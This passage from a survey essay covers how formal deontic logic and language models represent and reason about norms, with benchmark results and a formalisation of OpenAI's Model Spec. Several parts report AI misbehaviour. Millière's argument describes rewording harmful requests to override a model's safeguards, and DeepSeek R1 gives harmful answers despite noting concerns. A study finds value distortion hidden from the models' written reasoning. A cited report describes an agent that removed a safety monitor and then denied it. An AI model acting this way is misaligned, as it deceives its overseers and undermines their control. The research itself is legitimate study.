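2. The algorithm starts with the action's argument alone and adds one attack between arguments at a time. It searches for the graph that makes the fewest wrong predictions, and among equally accurate graphs it prefers the one with the fewest attacks.
3. To predict a new case, it removes every argument whose fact is absent. It then accepts the arguments that nothing attacks, rejects those they attack, and repeats. If it accepts the action's argument, it predicts the action.

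A fact can also support the action by attacking an argument against it. A second version of ARIA represents support directly.

Alcaraz compared both versions with a support vector machine, the statistical method that the Andersons had rejected as too opaque. Each algorithm learned from 70% of the cases and predicted the rest. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over ten runs.

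| Dataset | Support vector machine | ARIA | ARIA with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in Congress | 95.6 | 95.7 | 95.9 |
| Breast cancer | 95.1 | 94.4 | 94.3 |
| Heart disease | 57.8 | 79.3 | 70.7 |
| Iris flowers | 96.0 | 93.3 | 93.5 |
| Wine | 99.1 | 91.7 | 96.7 |
| Thyroid disease | 93.5 | 94.3 | 97.0 |

ARIA has a higher average accuracy than the support vector machine, 91.5% against 89.5%, but only because the support vector machine did so badly on heart disease. On the other five datasets, the support vector machine averages 95.9% and ARIA 93.9%. This is a small loss of accuracy for a graph that people can read, though none of the six datasets is about norms.

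Another test used 200 decisions from the online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. Both versions of ARIA predicted 98.4% of the test cases correctly. In one scenario, the car could save either two people crossing legally or five crossing illegally, and both versions chose the two. The original version's explanation was that the two were crossing legally and both groups had the same number of children, which implies that a different number of children could have changed the decision. In the other version's graph, nothing could outweigh the legal crossing, so the data fit two different norms equally well.

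The Andersons' programs learned from ethicists' verdicts about what people should do, whereas ARIA learns from people's actual behavior. If most drivers speed on empty roads, ARIA could learn an exception to the speed limit for empty roads.

### Translation by language models

Language models can translate norms far faster than people. Horner and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, on 22 passages about complaints, taken from an Australian telecommunications code. Experts had written 52 rules for these passages. With instructions and three examples, GPT-4o produced 47 rules, of which 32 matched an expert's rule in both conditions and conclusion. After more training on 44 other passages, it produced 45 rules, of which 36 matched. The models labelled every obligation, permission and prohibition correctly in the experiments that Horner and colleagues compared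 with earlier work.

Most of the models' errors concerned conditions and vocabulary. Under the code, a supplier may close a complaint only if the customer consents or the supplier has complied with certain other clauses. The models created a term for compliance with those clauses but did not use it when they translated the clauses. No rule could then establish that the supplier had complied, so compliance could never permit the supplier to close a complaint. The models also used several names for the same fact, such as "resolveIn15Days" and "resolvedBy15Days", which a theorem prover treats as unrelated. Horner and colleagues left out the superiority relation because the passages seldom needed it, so they did not test whether models can rank conflicting rules.

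Sorting norms into obligations, permissions and prohibitions was harder in other texts. Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya (2026), in *PolicyKG*, used language models to translate 443 rules from a university's policies into deontic formulas. The program produced a formula for 79.2% of the rules. It identified the type of rule correctly in 86.9% of cases, but always answering "obligation" would have been correct in 69.5%. On 200 clauses from lease contracts, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was only 0.04 for permissions. Leases often express a permission as "shall be entitled to", but the program associated "shall" with obligation.

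Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, gave GPT-4.1 twenty rules from German court decisions about solid white lines on roads to translate into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Given 19 examples, the model translated 12 rules correctly. Without examples, but with instructions to first identify the parts of the rule and describe the scene, it got 15 right. With so few rules, the difference could be due to chance. In one error, the model translated a lane for going straight ahead *or* turning left as a lane for doing both at once. All the methods failed on a rule that forbids drivers from starting to overtake if the lane is so narrow that they would have to cross the line. The model captured many exceptions introduced by "unless", but did not consistently specify which of two conflicting rules prevails.

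Exceptions to exceptions cause more trouble. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Statute to Control Flow*, tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on a benchmark of 2,290 provisions in Chinese and English. Models often applied the general rule and silently dropped a nested exception. Accuracy fell sharply as the nesting deepened, even among texts of the same length. The models usually found the relevant words but attached them to the wrong part of the rule. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues require every exception to appear twice in the translation, once as a condition of its own branch and once as an exclusion from the general rule. A program can then detect when either entry is missing.

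Such a check cannot detect an exception that is too broad. In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had one language-model agent draft rules and test cases for data protection law, while four others checked them. Human reviewers still found serious errors in drafts that had passed. In one case, a manufacturer hired a health provider to examine its workers. The law allows the provider to process their medical data, but the drafted rule applied this exception to the whole health programme, which allowed the manufacturer's personnel department to store workers' anxiety scores and details of their medication. Because the rule was valid and the reasoning consistent, only people who knew the law noticed the error.

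Stronger models released since then probably make fewer of these mistakes. But even with a perfect translation, a machine would still need to establish the facts before it could apply the norms.

### When a label is wrong

Formal agents get their facts from a *labelling function*. Alcaraz defines it as L: S → 2^AP, where S is the set of states and AP is the set of basic statements that norms can mention. L maps each state to the statements that are true in it. Constitutive norms then build on these labels. A program for Pac-Man can read the labels directly from the game, but a care robot has to work them out from cameras and microphones.

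Suppose the robot has these rules about events in the bedroom:

- r1: ⇒ ¬report (the robot ought not to report what happens)
- r2: fallen ⇒ report (if the patient has fallen, it ought to report this)
- r2 > r1

The patient falls and lies still, and the robot's vision system labels the scene "asleep" instead of "fallen". Rule r2 therefore does not apply, nothing opposes r1, and the logic derives O¬report. The proof is valid, but the robot leaves the patient on the floor. A normative supervisor would record no violation because it would use the same labels. An agent trained on those labels would learn that ignoring such falls carries no penalty.

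Nguyen and colleagues found a similar error in labels that a language model had drawn from a written case. In the case, Anna orders an asthma inhaler from an online pharmacy and leaves the box for marketing e-mails unticked. The case specifies that marketing is not necessary to fulfil her order, but the model labelled it necessary for the contract. The GDPR allows data processing that a contract requires, so a correct derivation from this label would permit the e-mails.

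### Open texture

Better cameras would help the robot recognise a fall, but they can't settle every question about how a word applies. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of rules *open texture*. Lawmakers cannot foresee every case, and until an unforeseen one arises, they have not decided what they want. Nobody has yet weighed the children's enjoyment of the toy car against the quiet of the park, and somebody has to make that choice because closer observation can't settle it.

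This is a problem for formal norms because a labelling function must either include "vehicle" among the labels or leave it out. Whoever designs the function makes that choice, perhaps without noticing. Leaving the term undefined only postpones the problem. GPT-4.1 translated "safe distance" as the condition "safe_distance" without specifying a distance, which Zin and colleagues consider faithful to the law but of limited use in a working vehicle. Lawniczak and Benzmüller suggest fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. A toy car might be a vehicle to degree 0.3, but somebody would still have to choose that number and the degree at which the ban applies.

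A better reply is that formal norms can leave room for such choices, as long as they make them visible. Hart himself thought that rules settle most ordinary cases. For the others, a designer can mark a term as open and refer doubtful cases to someone with the authority to decide. Similarly, when a text does not determine which clause prevails, Chen and colleagues flag the provision as ambiguous instead of forcing an answer. Once someone has decided a case, the decision can become a constitutive norm, such as "a toy car does not count as a vehicle in this park", which others can inspect, apply to later cases and revise.

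This works well when doubtful cases are rare and can wait. A care robot that finds a patient on the floor may have to decide immediately whether the patient is in danger, and "harm" is open to dispute far more often than "vehicle". If a trained classifier decides what counts as harm, an inspector can follow the derivation from "harm" to the robot's action. But much of the moral judgement happens in the earlier step from the camera image to the word "harm", which has no derivation to inspect.

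## How well do language models reason about obligations and conflicting duties?

A designer could skip the labels and formal rules, describe the care robot's situation to a language model in plain English, and ask what the robot ought to do. To answer well, the model would have to recognise that the promise of privacy creates an obligation, infer what that obligation implies, and decide whether the duty to get help overrides it. Researchers have mostly tested these three abilities separately, and a model can have one without the others. Most published scores are for models released in 2024 and 2025, which newer models have overtaken. The scores are out of date, but they show what kinds of mistake to look for.

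### Drawing inferences

*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando et al., 2025) tested five models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4. In two tasks, the models had to decide whether a conclusion followed from its premises. One task used 11 patterns of inference from a single premise, such as "You are not required to attend, so you are permitted not to attend". The other used eight patterns of syllogism, which combine a general rule with a fact.

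They also wrote problems of the same form about *epistemic* reasoning, which concerns what is certain or possible given what one knows. For example, inferring "it is possible" from "it is certain" has the same form as inferring "it is permitted" from "it is obligatory". Cognitive scientists commonly assume that people find reasoning about norms easier than epistemic reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-4o.

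| Problems | No examples | With worked examples | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single premise, norms | 84.2 | 97.0 | 85.3 |
| Single premise, certainty | 93.8 | 92.3 | 91.7 |
| Syllogisms, norms | 78.3 | 92.3 | 85.9 |
| Syllogisms, certainty | 62.9 | 84.0 | 76.9 |

When given no examples, GPT-4o did better on syllogisms about norms than on those about certainty, but worse on single-premise inferences about norms. Most of the single-premise gap comes from three patterns containing "or" that were tested only for norms. On the eight patterns that both sets share, it scored 90.6% for norms and 93.8% for certainty.

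The hardest shared pattern was the inference from obligation to permission, which GPT-4o accepted only 57% of the time. It always accepted the logically equivalent inference from "not permitted" to "not obligatory", so its answers were inconsistent. The wording partly explains the inconsistency. When told that someone must look after their health, GPT-4o refused to conclude that the person "can choose to" do so. This refusal is reasonable because "you can choose to" suggests in ordinary English that you may also choose not to.

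Ozeki and colleagues also tested Alf Ross's paradox, the inference from a duty to mail a letter to a duty to mail it or burn it, and counted rejecting it as correct. GPT-4o rejected such inferences 40% of the time without examples and every time with them. The examples included the letter case itself, so the improvement may only show that the model copied a pattern. Ozeki and colleagues raise this possibility about the examples in general.

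Some errors resembled the human tendency to accept an argument when its conclusion is believable, whether or not the conclusion follows. GPT-4o scored 94% on single-premise problems about norms that agreed with common sense, but 72% on those that contradicted it, such as problems in which nobody has to care for their children. A model with this weakness would be least reliable on the norms that seem strangest, which might include a hospital's rule against reporting what happens in a bedroom.

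Models also had trouble with negation. Suppose Mia must submit assignments if she is a first-year student, but she is not one. It does not follow that she need not submit any, because another rule may require it, yet models often accepted this kind of inference. A robot that made the same mistake would assume it had no duty whenever one reason for the duty was missing.

Models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer have done much better on a related test. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) used a well-known puzzle in which the player chooses which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. If the rule is "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", the right cards are "blood" and "no gloves". Fewer than 10% of people solve the abstract version, which uses numbers and letters.

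Two reasoning models from 2025, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B, scored 100% and 98.8% on 80 puzzles about norms without being shown examples. Among models without reasoning training, Llama 3.3 70B scored 62.5% and the small Gemma 3 4B scored 17.5%. Every model did worse on abstract rules, where gpt-oss-120b scored 70%. Obligation may not explain this difference, because the rules about norms also described familiar situations, while the abstract rules paired arbitrary things.

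### Applying long sets of rules

Real norms are usually longer than the rule about gloves. In *DeonticBench*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) collected 6,232 questions about US taxes, immigration appeals, housing law and airline baggage fees. They tested models separately on some of the hardest, including 35 tax calculations. With the statute in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 41% of these calculations correctly, o3 34% and GPT-5.2 21%. With so few cases, each figure could be off by about 15 percentage points in either direction.

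Stronger models did better when they could look up the law. Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *DAR*, put the statute in a file and let the model search it with ordinary computer commands. GPT-5.2 rose from 30% to 60% on the hard tax problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 36% to 54%. The models could also use Python for arithmetic, so better searching may not explain the whole gain. Weaker models got worse. Qwen3.5-35B, for example, fell from 34% to 11% and used far more text to reach its wrong answers. The researchers had switched off GPT-5.2's reasoning, so its scores probably understate what it could do at the time.

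### Recognising an obligation

Park and colleagues found that words such as "must" and "should" lead language models to identify obligations where people do not, which they call *deontological keyword bias*. For example, "You should have an umbrella when it rains" is good advice, but nobody has a moral or legal duty to carry one. If a model starts from an obligation that does not exist, valid reasoning can still lead it to a wrong conclusion.

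One study added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to 445 sentences about duties and 445 about everyday situations, then asked models whether each sentence was deontic. The added words raised the share of everyday sentences that GPT-4o classified as deontic from 2% to 98%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 0% to 54%. Adding "must not" had a similar effect.

People also respond to these words, but less strongly. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation).

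| Sentences | Word such as "must" | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| About duties | Absent | 3.11 | 0.30 |
| About duties | Present | 4.17 | 4.95 |
| Everyday | Absent | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| Everyday | Present | 3.33 | 4.90 |

GPT-4o therefore wrongly detected obligations in everyday sentences that contained a keyword, and missed obligations in sentences that described duties without a keyword. Missing obligations could matter more for a care robot, since a patient who says "Please keep this between us" has used none of the keywords.

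Part of the effect may come from the wording of the question. Linguists call a sentence "deontic" if it contains a word such as "must" in the sense of obligation, so GPT-4o may have answered a question about grammar. When Park and colleagues asked whether a sentence required compliance in all cases, GPT-4o almost never said yes for the everyday sentences, with or without a keyword. Other models still showed the bias under this stricter question.

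As a remedy, Park and colleagues propose a longer prompt that asks the model to explain its reasoning and includes two examples of sentences that express an obligation and two that do not, chosen so that the keyword alone does not reveal the answer. For everyday sentences with a keyword, this prompt lowered the average share of positive answers across six models from 88% to 28%. Examples without the request for reasoning lowered it to 41%. For sentences about duties, the share stayed at 95%. However, they used different examples for the two kinds of sentence, so the test does not show that a single prompt would work for both.

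They also wrote 110 scenarios in which someone cannot fulfil an obligation, and asked whether the person still had to comply. Here the keywords made little difference. Apparently, a model can give too much weight to "must" when labelling a sentence but not rely on the word when reasoning about a situation.

Mislabelling can still cause harm when a program turns documents into norms. In the university policies that Kaewsawee and colleagues translated, the small model Mistral 7B classified 22 of 75 permissions as obligations. In their own writing, models make the opposite error and use the language of obligation too rarely. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) reports that people giving personal advice used words such as "must" and "have to" about 50 times per 10,000 words, while eleven models used them between 13 and 34 times.

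A model may also recognize that something is wrong but fail to identify the duty involved. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared the reasons that people and models chose for their moral judgements. When the question was whether an excuse cancelled a duty, people most often judged the excuse irrelevant (38%), while leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57%). The models also cited promise-keeping much less often than people did, and harm, respect and justice more often. Such a model might identify the danger to the fallen patient but give too little weight to the promise.

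### Inferring which duty someone puts first

When two duties conflict, an assistant acting for somebody needs to know which one that person would put first. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can work this out from a person's past choices. It paired six of Ross's duties, leaving out gratitude, and five social values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz with 20 superficial preferences, such as for formal or informal language.

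In one example, a user chooses between two AI tools for reviewing contracts. One tries not to harm the people involved and adapts to its user, but may leave its past mistakes uncorrected. The other corrects its mistakes and always works in the same way. The test has two stages:

1. The model sees 5, 20 or 40 choices in which the user always prefers the tool that avoids harm and adapts. The user may be putting non-maleficence above reparation, or may simply like tools that adapt.
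2. The test question swaps the superficial features. One tool now avoids harm but never adapts, while the other corrects its mistakes and adapts. The model predicts which one the user would choose.

The measure is the *deep value generalisation rate*:

rate = predictions that follow the duty or value ÷ all predictions

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested nine models released between 2024 and April 2025: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, three sizes of GPT-4.1, two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash and two of Llama 3. A model that always followed the duty would score 1, one that always followed the superficial feature would score 0, and one that guessed would score about 0.5. The average was 0.30, and every model scored below 0.5. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones, and showing models 40 choices instead of 5 made almost no difference. Fidelity was among the duties models followed least.

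A low score does not necessarily mean the model made a mistake, because the user's choices fit both explanations equally well. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that it is not always reasonable to predict that the user will choose the option that follows the duty. In their validation studies, they told human participants which value the user preferred, so the results do not show what people would infer from the choices alone.

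In a follow-up experiment, Ashkinaze and colleagues removed the ambiguity by explicitly instructing the models to generalise the deeper value, but the average rose only to 0.33. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without this instruction lowered the average to 0.25, apparently because the models' reasoning focused on the superficial features. The models accurately matched values to options when told which values the options embodied, but had difficulty inferring the value from a series of choices.

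The benchmark tests whether a model can predict which duty a user has already decided to put first, not whether it can settle the conflict itself. A model could predict people's priorities badly and still give good advice about whether to break a promise to help accident victims, or the reverse.

### Millière's argument that alignment is shallow

Developers commonly train language models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Ashkinaze and colleagues compare these aims to Ross's beneficence, fidelity and non-maleficence, and they can conflict in the same way. Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, uses Ross's distinction between prima facie and all-things-considered duties to argue that models cannot resolve such conflicts reliably:

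1. Any set of norms will sometimes conflict. A request for dangerous information, for example, sets helpfulness against harmlessness.
2. People can resolve a conflict by deliberating. They consider how relevant and how strong each norm is in the situation, and can override their first reaction.
3. Developers align models mainly by rewarding the responses that people prefer. This strengthens a model's disposition to respond in certain ways to certain kinds of prompt, but does not teach it to weigh norms.
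4. When a prompt triggers two conflicting dispositions, its wording determines which one wins. Someone who wants a harmful answer can therefore word the request to make helpfulness more prominent.

Millière calls this kind of alignment *shallow*. Developers can train a model to resist each trick they discover, but the training does not carry over well to new ones.

Reasoning models challenge this argument because they write out something that looks like deliberation. Millière replies that real deliberation would require a model to detect conflicts between norms even in unfamiliar situations, judge how relevant and strong each norm is, weigh them to resolve the conflict, and act on the result. DeepSeek R1, from January 2025, sometimes wrote down a safety concern in its reasoning and then gave the harmful answer anyway. Millière illustrates this with individual examples, which do not show how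 often it happens.

One objection is that people fall for similar manipulation, as when a caller posing as a colleague talks an employee into revealing a password. Millière answers that people usually fail when something stops them from deliberating, such as time pressure or stress, and that models don't have these limits. But a model that fails under manipulation might be deliberating badly rather than not deliberating. Tests on dilemmas that don't involve trying to trick the model provide better evidence of which is happening.

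### Evidence from reasoning models

In *CLASH*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025) collected 345 human-written dilemmas about high-stakes situations, such as who should receive a kidney. They described characters with different values and asked 14 models whether each character would find a certain action acceptable. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "ambiguous".

Reasoning models from 2025 were usually right when a character recognised both values but put one first, with GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet both scoring 95%. They were also good at predicting that the character would still feel uneasy about the choice. GPT-5 scored 99% on this, compared with 71% for the older GPT-4o. These results count against the view that models overlook one norm whenever another is more prominent. They also fit Ross's view that a duty still applies when another outweighs it.

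Results were much worse when a character valued both sides equally, so the right answer was "ambiguous". Claude 4 Sonnet scored 51%, GPT-5 24% and DeepSeek 3.1 12%, while random guessing would score 33%. The best result, 63%, came from Mistral 123B, which is not a reasoning model. A designer who wanted a robot to refer evenly balanced conflicts to a person could not have relied on GPT-5 to identify them.

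Some models' reasoning identified the conflict, but their answers did not reflect it. In one dilemma, a bank employee must either take money from a customer's account without consent or let a colleague lose her job. Qwen3-32B's reasoning alternated between the two values, but its answer was "no" when the correct answer was "ambiguous". Millière describes the same gap between deliberation and action, but here it occurred without manipulation.

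Research on models' internal workings also suggests that recognising a conflict and resolving it are separate steps. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) used *probes*, simple classifiers that look for a concept in a model's internal activity. When two moral concerns conflicted, the probes could trace about 12% of the model's representation to them, and both contributed about equally to that part. The model therefore seems to represent the conflict before settling it, though the probes leave the other 88% or so unexplained.

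Written reasoning may not reveal how a model reached its decision. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 640 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. Models appealed more to duties and fairness when they reasoned before deciding, and more to outcomes, such as the number of lives saved, when they decided first and explained afterwards. This is a problem for Moor's proposal to judge a machine by the quality of its justifications, because an inspector who asked for a justification after the decision could get a different kind of reason from the one the model would have given beforehand.

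Newer models have not fully closed this gap. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several versions of Claude on tasks where a model's own values could distort its answer. On a task about a bet and a donation, the Claude and Gemini models showed much more distortion than GPT-5.5, and the Claude models' reasoning disclosed it least. On a task about choosing activities, Claude models with maximum reasoning showed no distortion, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed some, mostly hidden. The researchers chose tasks partly because early tests had produced the effect in Claude, so the results do not rank the models fairly. On the donation task, more reasoning was associated with less distortion, which suggests that deliberation can help even when it does not fully disclose the distortion.

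Developers can also train models to deliberate about norms. Millière considers OpenAI's *deliberative alignment* a promising step. This method teaches a model to consult written safety policies as it reasons, then rewards it for applying them well. With this training, OpenAI's o1 refused more harmful requests and fewer legitimate ones, but still failed against 28% of the strongest attacks in one benchmark. Practice in moral argument alone may have mixed effects. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), models trained to argue about dilemmas between two duties became more decisive but also easier to sway.

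## What can formal norms add to a language model?

A language model's argument about duties can sound convincing but depend on an unstated premise. Theorem provers can detect such gaps, and researchers have used one to check arguments that models write. Researchers have also used a solver, a related program, to select the dilemmas a model trains on. The same logic can help people find gaps in the principles that AI companies publish for their models.

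### Checking a model's argument

Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, combined a language model with a theorem prover. Each of their test cases has premises, a conclusion and an explanation that should connect them, all in English. For example:

- *Premises*: A patient who is severely confused because of a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. You should respect others' autonomy. Promoting others' wellbeing is good.
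- *Conclusion*: You ought to give the treatment.
- *Explanation*: The refusal would normally be a reason not to treat, and the benefit is a reason to treat. But the patient is not competent, so the refusal is not an autonomous decision, and only the reason to treat remains.

The system processes a case in four steps:

1. The language model translates the case into a chosen logic and sketches a proof.
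2. A program checks that the formulas are well formed and that the premises and explanation do not contradict each other.
3. The prover tries to derive the conclusion.
4. If it fails, the language model sees which step failed and revises the explanation. The system allows up to three revisions.

Farjami and colleagues used the LogiKEy framework to switch between ordinary first-order logic, which has no operators for obligation, and three deontic logics: standard deontic logic, Åqvist's system E, and the logic of Carmo and Jones. They tested the four logics on 103 cases, 47 of which were about bioethics. The rest covered common sense, default assumptions, classical logic, and the relations between notions such as obligation and permission. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the system found a proof with each of two older language models.

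| Logic | All cases, GPT-4o | All cases, DeepSeek-V1 | Bioethics, GPT-4o | Bioethics, DeepSeek-V1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 39.8 | 42.7 | 12.8 | 14.9 |
| Standard deontic | 77.7 | 76.7 | 76.6 | 68.1 |
| System E | 51.5 | 60.2 | 38.3 | 53.2 |
| Carmo and Jones | 74.8 | 61.2 | 83.0 | 66.0 |

The choice of logic mattered much more than the choice of language model. Replacing first-order logic with standard deontic logic almost doubled the success rate. First-order logic has no built-in principle that whatever is obligatory is permitted, so the language model has to supply such principles itself. However, first-order logic did best on the ten common-sense cases, with success rates of 80% for GPT-4o and 90% for DeepSeek-V1.

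In the case of the feverish patient, only the logic of Carmo and Jones led to a proof. With first-order logic or standard deontic logic, the language model treated "is a reason for" as a label with no logical connection to what one ought to do. With the logic of Carmo and Jones, it wrote each reason as a conditional obligation. It then added to the explanation that the obligation to provide life-saving treatment "takes precedence" when a refusal is not autonomous.

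The moral conclusion depends mostly on that sentence. The prover confirmed that the conclusion follows from the sentence, but not that the sentence is true. The conclusion was also fixed in advance, and the language model could revise the explanation until the proof succeeded. Presumably it could equally have completed an argument for withholding the treatment. Farjami and colleagues say they make no claim about how anyone should judge the cases. Their success rate therefore shows how often the system can make an argument valid. Making arguments valid is useful for finding hidden premises, but not for choosing between verdicts.

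The good results for standard deontic logic also warrant some caution. None of the dataset's categories covers contrary-to-duty obligations, where that logic fails. The more expressive logics led to more malformed formulas, at least with DeepSeek-V1, whose syntax error rate rose from 3.9% in first-order logic to 19.4% in the logic of Carmo and Jones.

### Verifying dilemmas for training

*Consistency Is Not Validity*, from October 2026, used a solver called Z3 to prepare training material. Z3 determines whether a set of constraints can all be true together. The researchers wanted dilemmas with no easy compromise, so they described each one as a premise P and two duties, D₁ and D₂, and ran three tests:

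1. P and D₁ can be true together.
2. P and D₂ can be true together.
3. P, D₁ and D₂ cannot all be true together.

The care robot's dilemma passes the test. Let P be "if the patient gets help, the robot reports the fall", D₁ be "the patient gets help" and D₂ be "the robot does not report the fall". Given P, the robot can fulfil either duty, but not both.

A language model, Gemma-4 31B, extracted 185 possible dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Pride and Prejudice*, and translated them into constraints. Of these, 156 passed all three tests. The tests also showed that in 20 of 130 invented dilemmas, an agent could fulfill both duties.

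The encoding is easy to get wrong. The researchers' instructions to Gemma include an example about a man who steals bread for a starving child. Its premise is that he stole the bread, which already makes the duty not to steal impossible to fulfil, so the example would fail the second test.

The researchers then combined each of the 156 dilemmas with five ethical frameworks, such as Kantian ethics and utilitarianism. A smaller model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight arguments for each combination and compared them in pairs. The training rewarded the arguments the model preferred. The researchers tested the model on other material before and after training.

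| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options are reordered | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Identifies the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more consistent and more direct, but its moral judgement did not improve. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to reach them, and that the user's premise is the easiest one to use. The training did not penalise the use of a false premise. They have not tested this explanation directly, but another result fits it. When they gave the untrained model four selected examples in its prompt, it changed its verdict in 2.1% of the reordered dilemmas, yet it accepted the user's framing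 in 29% of cases.

These results do not show what the solver contributed, because every training run used dilemmas that had passed its tests. In Ross's terms, Z3 confirmed that two prima facie duties conflicted, but the model had to determine the all-things-considered duty. Z3's constraints could not express that preventing serious harm outweighs keeping a promise. The researchers propose adding weights, similar to the weak constraints of Hatschka and colleagues, but someone would have to choose those weights.

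### Writing a published rulebook as defeasible rules

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains its system of priorities, the *chain of command*. Every policy and instruction has a level of authority, and the higher level prevails in a conflict. Users and developers can override defaults but not hard rules. OpenAI (2025) had already stated the basic principle as a rule with exceptions: the model should obey instructions unless they fall into certain categories. The company revised the Spec in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) found in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the hierarchy was fundamentally unchanged.

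OpenAI illustrates the chain of command with two requests. If a user asks for help making a bomb, the hard safety rules should prevail. If a user asks the model to "roast" them, meaning to insult them for fun, the request should generally prevail over a lower-ranking policy against abuse. In defeasible deontic logic, where each arrow leads to an obligation, the passage becomes:

- r1: ⇒ ¬bomb (the model ought not to help make a bomb)
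- r2: asked for bomb ⇒ bomb
- r3: ⇒ ¬insult (the model ought not to insult the user)
- r4: asked for roast ⇒ insult
- r1 > r2
- r4 > r3

These rules give the intended results. The model refuses to help with the bomb, insults a user who requests it, and otherwise insults nobody.

Now suppose that the user began the conversation by asking the model never to insult them, and later asks for a roast. This adds a rule:

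- r5: asked for no insults ⇒ ¬insult

Both requests come from the user, so the levels of authority do not rank r4 and r5. The logic derives neither obligation, and the model may do either. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the Spec's February 2025 version resolved conflicts within a level by ranking explicit instructions above implicit ones, and then later instructions above earlier ones. That gives r4 > r5, but the opposite order of requests would give r5 > r4. The priorities therefore have to depend on the conversation, as they can in Horty's variable priority theories.

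A harder conflict comes from the October revision. Mowshowitz reports that it requires the model to flag any evidence of misalignment, and that it gives new emphasis to hard rules against exposing private information. Suppose the evidence is a log containing somebody's medical details:

- r6: evidence of misalignment ⇒ flag
- r7: flagging exposes private details ⇒ ¬flag

If both rules have the same authority and nothing else in the Spec ranks them, the logic derives neither obligation, as in the care robot's dilemma. Like the robot, the model might be able to report the problem while leaving out most of the details, but the rules would have to provide for that.

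A program could try different combinations of facts and list those in which applicable rules conflict and none prevails. The list could help OpenAI choose better examples for the Spec. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, and so do not show what the model should do in difficult cases.

Formalising a passage can also reveal an ambiguity. OpenAI acknowledges that "Do not lie" can conflict with "Be warm", and says the model should be polite but avoid white lies that could amount to sycophancy and be against the user's interest. This could forbid all white lies or only those that fit this description, and whoever writes the formal rule has to choose. Only the second reading could allow the model to tell a user who has just given a dull wedding speech that it went well.

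### After a violation

The passage also lacks instructions for what the model should do after breaking a rule. If it has lied to a user, the prohibition on lying still applies, but no rule requires it to correct the lie. A designer could add a second conclusion to the prohibition, requiring the model to correct any lie it tells, just as Governatori and colleagues added the penalty for unlicensed lending.

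The duty to flag evidence of misalignment partly fills this gap, because the evidence may concern the model's own conduct. For example, Constantin reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) that one of OpenAI's agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Under this duty, the denial would be a further violation. However, the duty does not specify what the model owes to someone who has relied on a lie, and a constitutive norm would have to determine which lapses count as evidence of misalignment.

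### What the formal version loses

The rule about roasts has already lost the word "generally" and the requirement to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter. Hints can also override some defaults, such as those about tone. A user who has traded insults with the model for an hour may want a roast without having asked for one, but r4 applies only if someone or something first decides that the exchange counts as a request.

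Other parts of the Spec are not written as rules. To limit side effects, for example, the model should avoid irreversible actions, keep its actions in proportion to the task, and balance these aims against finishing quickly. OpenAI offers this guidance "without pretending there is a single mechanical rule". A priority order could not replace it, because several small risks together may outweigh a benefit greater than any one of them. Ranking single reasons failed in the same way in the case of the two aunts.

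A formal analysis also tests only the document, not whether models follow it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of test scenarios that OpenAI uses to investigate whether they do. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

### Rules or learned judgement?

A critic could argue that capable models no longer need such rules. In the canal example, the designer had to add a defeater for the lifeguard and another rule for the lifeguard's cry for help. A language model may recognise both exceptions from a description. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, reasoning models were also good at predicting what someone who put one value first would choose. OpenAI has also found some rules unnecessary. The Spec once advised models to show their work before answering difficult calculations, but newer models learned to do this in training. In October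 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* called for models that use good judgement in situations their instructions do not address.

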